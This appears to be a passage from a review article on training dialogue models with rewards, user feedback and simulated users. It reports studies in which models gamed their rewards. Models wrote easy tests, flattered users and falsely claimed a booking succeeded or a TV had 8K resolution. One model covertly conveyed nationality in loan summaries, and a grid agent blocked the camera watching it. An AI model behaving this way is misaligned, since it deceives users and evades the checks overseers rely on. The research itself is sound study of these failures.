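A developer who wants a realistic partner could reward a model for writing what a person would write. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared this approach with likelihood training. The study trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next turn, using about 11,000 everyday, human-written conversations from the DailyDialog dataset.

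Two versions learned from a judge's scores. For each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate replies, and a judge based on the same Qwen model compared them with the real reply, giving each up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including the same information. Two other versions learned to raise the log-probability of the real reply. In each pair, one version replied directly and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

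The transcripts contain no reasoning to imitate, so likelihood training has to work around this. Let x be the conversation so far, y the real reply and z the model's reasoning. The probability of the reply is an average over everything the model might write as reasoning, and Gandhi and colleagues maximise a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(y | x) = log [average of p(y | x, z)] ≥ average of log p(y | x, z)

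Suppose the model is equally likely to produce either of two lines of reasoning, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. The left side is log 0.25 = −1.39, and the right side is (−0.92 − 2.30) ÷ 2 = −1.61. Training raises the right side by making the real reply more probable after the reasoning the model has written, and by favouring reasoning that makes the real reply more probable than other reasoning does.

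Two people then compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which were which. A win rate of 50 percent would mean they had no overall preference.

| Training | Judge's score at the end (out of 2) | Average log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
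| Judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood, no reasoning | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Training with the judge raised the judge's scores but made the models worse at predicting people, and neither version won a comparison. Their replies were long and overly agreeable, repeated details from the conversation, and sometimes offered several alternatives in parentheses. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models exploited the judge in other ways. Likelihood training improved both the log-probability of real replies and the win rate. Adding reasoning improved the log-probability further but raised the win rate by only 2.5 points, or about five of the 200 judgements.

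The judge was weak, which probably explains much of the failure. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to fool, but using it for training would have cost too much. Even so, a perfect judge of similarity would not produce a realistic speaker. Suppose people answer a question with "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent, and a model says "yes" with probability q. If the reward is 1 for matching the real answer, its average is

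0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

which is highest when q is 1, so the model should always say "yes". The average log-probability is

0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is highest when q is 0.6, the rate at which people say it.

Next-utterance prediction is therefore suited to modelling people, even where it isn't suited to helping them. Vinyals and Le's objection doesn't apply to a simulated user, which is supposed to match what people say, including vague requests and abrupt departures that would be faults in an assistant.

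UserLM-8b doesn't solve the problem of hidden knowledge. It receives a summary of the user's aim, but it has no laptop on which to try a remedy, so if it writes that one worked, it is guessing from the conversation. Old data can also limit a user model. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes during training.

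### Judging more than the last reply

A reward model for whole conversations also needs suitable training data. It learns from pairs of conversations by maximising

log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

where R is a conversation's score and σ turns the difference into a probability, as in InstructGPT's reward model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, point out that in widely used collections, most pairs either contain a single exchange or differ only in the final reply. A model can do well on such pairs without learning to recognise problems that develop over several turns.

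They created pairs that differ throughout:

1. They took the opening of a recorded conversation and made two copies of it.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro continued both copies for up to five turns, playing the user and the assistant.
3. In the better copy, the assistant answered the user's actual request. In the worse copy, it made up a similar request and answered that one instead.
4. They removed the made-up request, so the reply simply appeared to miss the point.

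They added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the combined set. To test it, they had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and used the reward model to choose which one to send. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those guided by a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs. The advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly tests single replies, also rose slightly, from 85.7 to 87.2 percent.

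Gemini both wrote the extra pairs and judged the results, so the reward model may have learned Gemini's preferences rather than people's. Some of the gain may also come from having more data, because the comparison didn't include a version with 31,000 extra pairs that differed only in the final reply. The new pairs also don't require much attention to the whole conversation, since every reply in the worse copy misses the point and a model could detect the problem from any one of them.

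### Learning from users' reactions

Real users continue the conversation and give some indication of how well it is going. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. They rewarded replies that led to positive sentiment, longer conversations, more typing or laughter (measured by counting each "ha"). They also rewarded replies that asked questions or resembled the user's message in meaning.

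They trained new chatbots on these recordings, using a penalty to keep them close to the original model, much like the one later used for InstructGPT. Without the penalty, a chatbot asked a question on every turn and made every reply as long as possible, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Chatbots trained with the penalty became polite and cheerful.

Ninety crowdworkers then chatted with the systems and rated them on five qualities, for a maximum of 35 points. Chatbots trained only on user sentiment scored 15.4, those trained only on conversation length scored 13.6, and those trained only on users' own up and down votes scored 13.0. People voted too rarely for the votes to be a good training signal. Each score was uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so the ranking isn't firm. The trained chatbots drew better reactions than the original model but did not get higher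 quality ratings, so favourable reactions are at best a partial measure of a good conversation.

The choice of signal also affected the results in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). Favouring replies that kept people talking tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. Combining conversation length with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17 to 8.5 percent.

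### Learning from what users say next

A user's next message often explains what was wrong with a reply. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. In about 26.5 percent of them, the user tried again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail, and only 1.25 percent expressed praise.

Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model revise each unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the revision to the original. Ten people preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 72.6 percent of comparisons. A second version scored several candidate replies against a summary of the user's past preferences, and people preferred it 74.0 percent of the time.

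Much of the first version's improvement did not come from the users' messages. An AI judge preferred the untrained model's replies to ChatGPT's recorded ones 32.5 percent of the time. This rose to 46.3 percent after training on new replies written without seeing the user's reaction, and to 52.0 percent when the revisions used that reaction. Without a reward model to filter out poor revisions, the gain shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The users had been talking to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced its replies with Llama's for training, so a complaint may not have fitted the reply it was paired with.

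Training on user feedback gave mixed results in Liu, Zhang and Choi's *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that had dissatisfied users, with or without seeing the users' feedback, and trained smaller models to imitate the new replies. For Vicuna-7B, one of these smaller models, using the feedback from WildChat raised the score on 80 short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered the WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow the stated requests less closely. Praise is also a biased signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

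Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message without a separate judge or a new reply. Their method calculates the probability of each word in the original reply twice, with and without showing the model what the user said next:

signal = log p(word | conversation, next message) − log p(word | conversation)

Training makes a word more probable if its signal is positive and less probable if it is negative. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose seeing the objection raises the model's probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers its probability of the comma that follows from 0.5 to 0.05. The signals are then +0.41 and −2.30, so the model learns to keep the answer and drop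 the explanation. If the user's next message is about something else, seeing it barely changes either probability, and the model learns very little.

They trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and its scores on four other measures also improved. With randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose only to 50.7 percent, and the score on hard maths and programming prompts fell slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but also did slightly worse on the hard prompts. When the researchers trained it to imitate the recorded replies instead, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9 percent, probably because older and weaker models had written many of those replies.

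The method can't distinguish a useful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards bad behaviour. It also uses only the next message, so a reply gets no credit for a benefit that appears several turns later. Users who leave without responding provide no signal, whether they got what they wanted or gave up.

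## What goes wrong when a model is rewarded for how a conversation ends?

Rewarding a model for how a conversation ends can teach it to raise its score in ways nobody wanted, including garbled language, stock phrases, flattery and lies. Researchers call this reward hacking. Training a model to imitate people limits the problem, because the model mostly produces things people would say. With a reward alone, if nonsense scores well, training makes it more probable. Many of the known cases come from rewards for a single reply, so the problem can arise without a long horizon, though a long horizon may give a model more ways to exploit a faulty score.

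### Keeping a model close to its starting point

Developers can restore some of the restraint with a penalty on divergence from the original model, like the one in InstructGPT's training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the best possible policy under this penalty:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the original model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

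Suppose the original model gives a useful reply a probability of 0.2 and a meaningless one 0.0001, but a faulty reward model scores the useful reply 0.5 and the meaningless one 1. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of the meaningless reply relative to the useful one by e⁵, or about 148. The trained model still gives about 13 useful replies for every meaningless one. If β is 0.05, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and meaningless replies outnumber useful ones 11 to 1.

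The penalty's strength is therefore a compromise. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a strong penalty holds the model back if the original model wasn't very good, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it, and that some recent large-scale training has dropped it. The penalty also depends on how improbable a reply was, not on how much harm it does, so a fluent lie may be penalized less than an unusual but honest answer.

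### When the language itself drifts

Lewis and colleagues' negotiation models drifted away from human language when both learned at the same time. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game to measure this kind of drift. One model translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated the English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. The researchers then rewarded the first model according to the probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption. The reward did not require the first model's translation to remain in English.

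The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

| Training | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, with no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Added reward for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Added rewards for probable English and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

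Without a constraint, the German improved while the English got much worse. One message about a man looking at a table ended by repeating "table" over and over. In one run, the first model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions that should have contained "child", and the second model learned to translate "punk" as the German word for child. About three quarters of the improvement in German came from training the second model alone, so the drift in the English added only about two points.

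Rewarding probable English made the messages more readable but didn't fully preserve their meaning. For example, a man in a black jacket became a man in a jacket. The third reward, which measured how well a message matched the picture, recovered more of the meaning. Both of these rewards also improved the German, so keeping the language readable didn't hurt performance on the task.

The language model scored the English without access to the French, so it could not penalize "punk" as a mistranslation of "child". InstructGPT's penalty compares a reply with what the original model would have written for the same prompt, so it should penalize such substitutions more heavily. Lee and colleagues did not test that kind of penalty. Each of their games consisted of a single message, so language can drift without a long conversation.

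Current assistants can pick up smaller habits in the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, this reward favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs for the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and two thirds of the uses of "goblin", but the habit also spread to responses without it. OpenAI found many examples with these words in the data that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate. Imitation can preserve a fault that a reward created when developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples.

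### Longer conversations, the same shortcuts

Training on longer conversations might expose such habits. Opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but a reward model could give lower scores when several replies in a row open that way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this idea in clinical counselling. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model using a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. They used MindEval, a separate test of mental health support conversations, to check whether the replies were really improving.

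They first rewarded the model for single replies. The score from the reward model kept rising over 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. About half of the fall in the MindEval score came from one of its five parts, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid set formulas. Clinical accuracy fell much less, by 0.12.

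In the longer version, another model played the patient, and the counsellor wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far. The average of these scores was the reward for the whole conversation, and training gave every reply the same credit. The outcome was similar. The MindEval score rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Some of the same habits returned, such as asking several questions at once.

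This is good evidence that spreading a faulty score over several turns doesn't fix it. It is weaker evidence about rewarding a true outcome, because the average measured the quality of the replies, not whether the patient was better off at the end.

Baldo and colleagues address this by updating the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty to a list, and a second model checks every new reply against that list. In training on single replies, this kept the MindEval score at about 3.84 towards the end, and it also prevented the decline in longer conversations. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 pairs that illustrated the known faults did not work, because the counselling model learned to exploit mostly different faults.

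### Which long-term goal?

A developer who wants to reward the outcome of an open conversation has to choose an outcome, and the easiest ones to record often matter more to the company than to the user. For example, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The reward model predicted whether a user would keep chatting after a reply. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

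They compared this with predicting whether users would accept a reply without asking for a new one, and with predicting both. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
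| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first reward lengthened conversations the most but brought the fewest people back, so conversation length is a poor measure of success even for a company that only wants returning users. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether people benefited from coming back.

This reward scored one reply at a time, but the score depended on what the user did next. The researchers got the best results by predicting whether the user would send at least two more messages. They used the reward only to select replies and did not retrain the chatbot, so the chatbot could not learn a plan that ran over many turns.

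A reward for a single reply can produce the opposite habit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly on predictions of whether a reply would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, often to close a conversation warmly. In a live test, the version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28 percent more of them, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model learned to write closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The training penalized divergence from the original model, but the penalty evidently did not prevent this habit.

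Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the assistant. That correlation didn't make hearts safe to reward, because a friendly goodbye may follow a good conversation without being what made it good.

### Flattery and manipulation

Rewards based on users' approval can do more harm when some users approve of bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged them. Even when only 2 percent of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone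 else appropriate advice.

In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Adding standard safety training also did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, although it improved the model's results on public tests for flattery and toxicity.

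These rewards covered only one or two turns. The researchers also tried up to ten turns, but training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. They still expect better methods for training over many turns to make manipulation more effective. The users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but doesn't measure how common that feedback is.

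A similar but less targeted problem appeared in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Its standard tests had looked good, and most users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that something was off.

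The training OpenAI describes rates one response to a prompt at a time. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This was the company's own early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

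*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) supports the concern about users' ratings. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort people's beliefs, or make value judgements and personal decisions for them. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Anthropic's preference model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, did not reliably discourage the risky ones either. People may sometimes want to hand over a decision, so a high rating is not always a mistake.

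Flattery can also build up over a conversation. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), ten turns of simulated disagreement made assistants more likely to adopt the user's view and to favour the user's immediate wishes over a long-term goal. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites a mathematical model in which sustained flattery can lead even an ideally rational person into delusion.

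Simulated users may be a poor way to study this build-up. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people and assistants made each other more sycophantic as a conversation continued. With simulated users, the assistant became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A developer who trains only with simulated users could therefore miss the escalation that occurs with people.

### The case for a short horizon

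Rewarding a model for later effects gives it an incentive to steer people towards them. Suppose a help-desk assistant earns a reward when the user marks a problem as solved. It could falsely tell the user at turn 2 that a repair takes a day to work, then ask them at turn 4 to close the case. The false claim earns no reward at turn 2, but training on the whole conversation would credit it with the later reward.

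Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive without making the model ignore the future. Instead of the total of present and future rewards, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what happens next. In the earlier laptop example, an overseer who knows the success rates can give an approval of 0.8 to asking what happened and 0.3 to guessing, so training favours the question even though it maximises reward over only one turn. Training rewards the false claim about the repair only if the overseer also thinks it is a good idea.

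Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks:

- **Writing code.** A Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which bad code could pass. MONA's model earned a lower reward in training, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.
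- **Judging loans.** The model first summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries without mentioning it. With MONA, it did about as well as is possible without using nationality.
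- **Pushing blocks.** In a simple grid game, an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one block and then score twice. With MONA, it pushed in a single block as intended.

In the first two tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward at the second step could also count toward the first. These results are therefore direct evidence about the horizon. But the tasks were artificial, had two steps, and didn't involve talking to a person. In the programming task, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

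MONA also has drawbacks. The model can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. MONA doesn't help either when a single reply can exploit the reward, and Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as their example. They intend the method for future systems whose plans people can't reliably judge, and don't recommend it for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited.

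### The case against

Training on one reply at a time has also caused problems. Training that rated individual responses made GPT-4o flatter users, and CollabLLM argues that next-turn rewards lead assistants to answer passively instead of asking what the user wants. MONA could in principle reward a good question, but only if overseers correctly predict where it will lead.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that even a rating at the end of a conversation comes too early. In their main experiment, an assistant advised simulated shoppers who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers measured the real benefit as follows:

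- −1 if the shopper bought a product without the feature
- 0 if they bought nothing
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid, if they bought a suitable one

A shopper who paid €500 when a suitable product cost €400 would score 0.8. Training the assistant on satisfaction at the end of the conversation raised it but pushed the average benefit below zero, so the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. For instance, the assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

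Liang and colleagues then simulated each purchase and showed the evaluator the result before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and real benefit now rose together. In a study with people, the assistant trained this way also produced better outcomes and higher satisfaction than one trained on immediate ratings. The researchers argue this works because an assistant can inflate a shopper's expectations but can't change whether the television has the feature.

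Farquhar and colleagues object that showing evaluators the consequences brings back the incentive MONA removes. In another version of the loan task, they based approval on the decisions of a separate, fixed model. The model in training learned to influence those decisions through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the results again. The same objection applies to CollabLLM's simulated future turns.

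The two experiments differ in how well the final score matched what the researchers wanted. Whether a television has a feature is easy to check, so judging the purchase afterwards corrected a false impression. The loan score rewarded the use of nationality, so letting the model look further ahead made it better at doing the wrong thing. Most conversations have no result as easy to check as a television's resolution, which strengthens the case for caution. But overseers' predictions can also be wrong, and a model trained on them will learn their errors.

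A developer can choose a horizon between one turn and the whole conversation. Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate horizons in the block game. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but it still completed the task without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.
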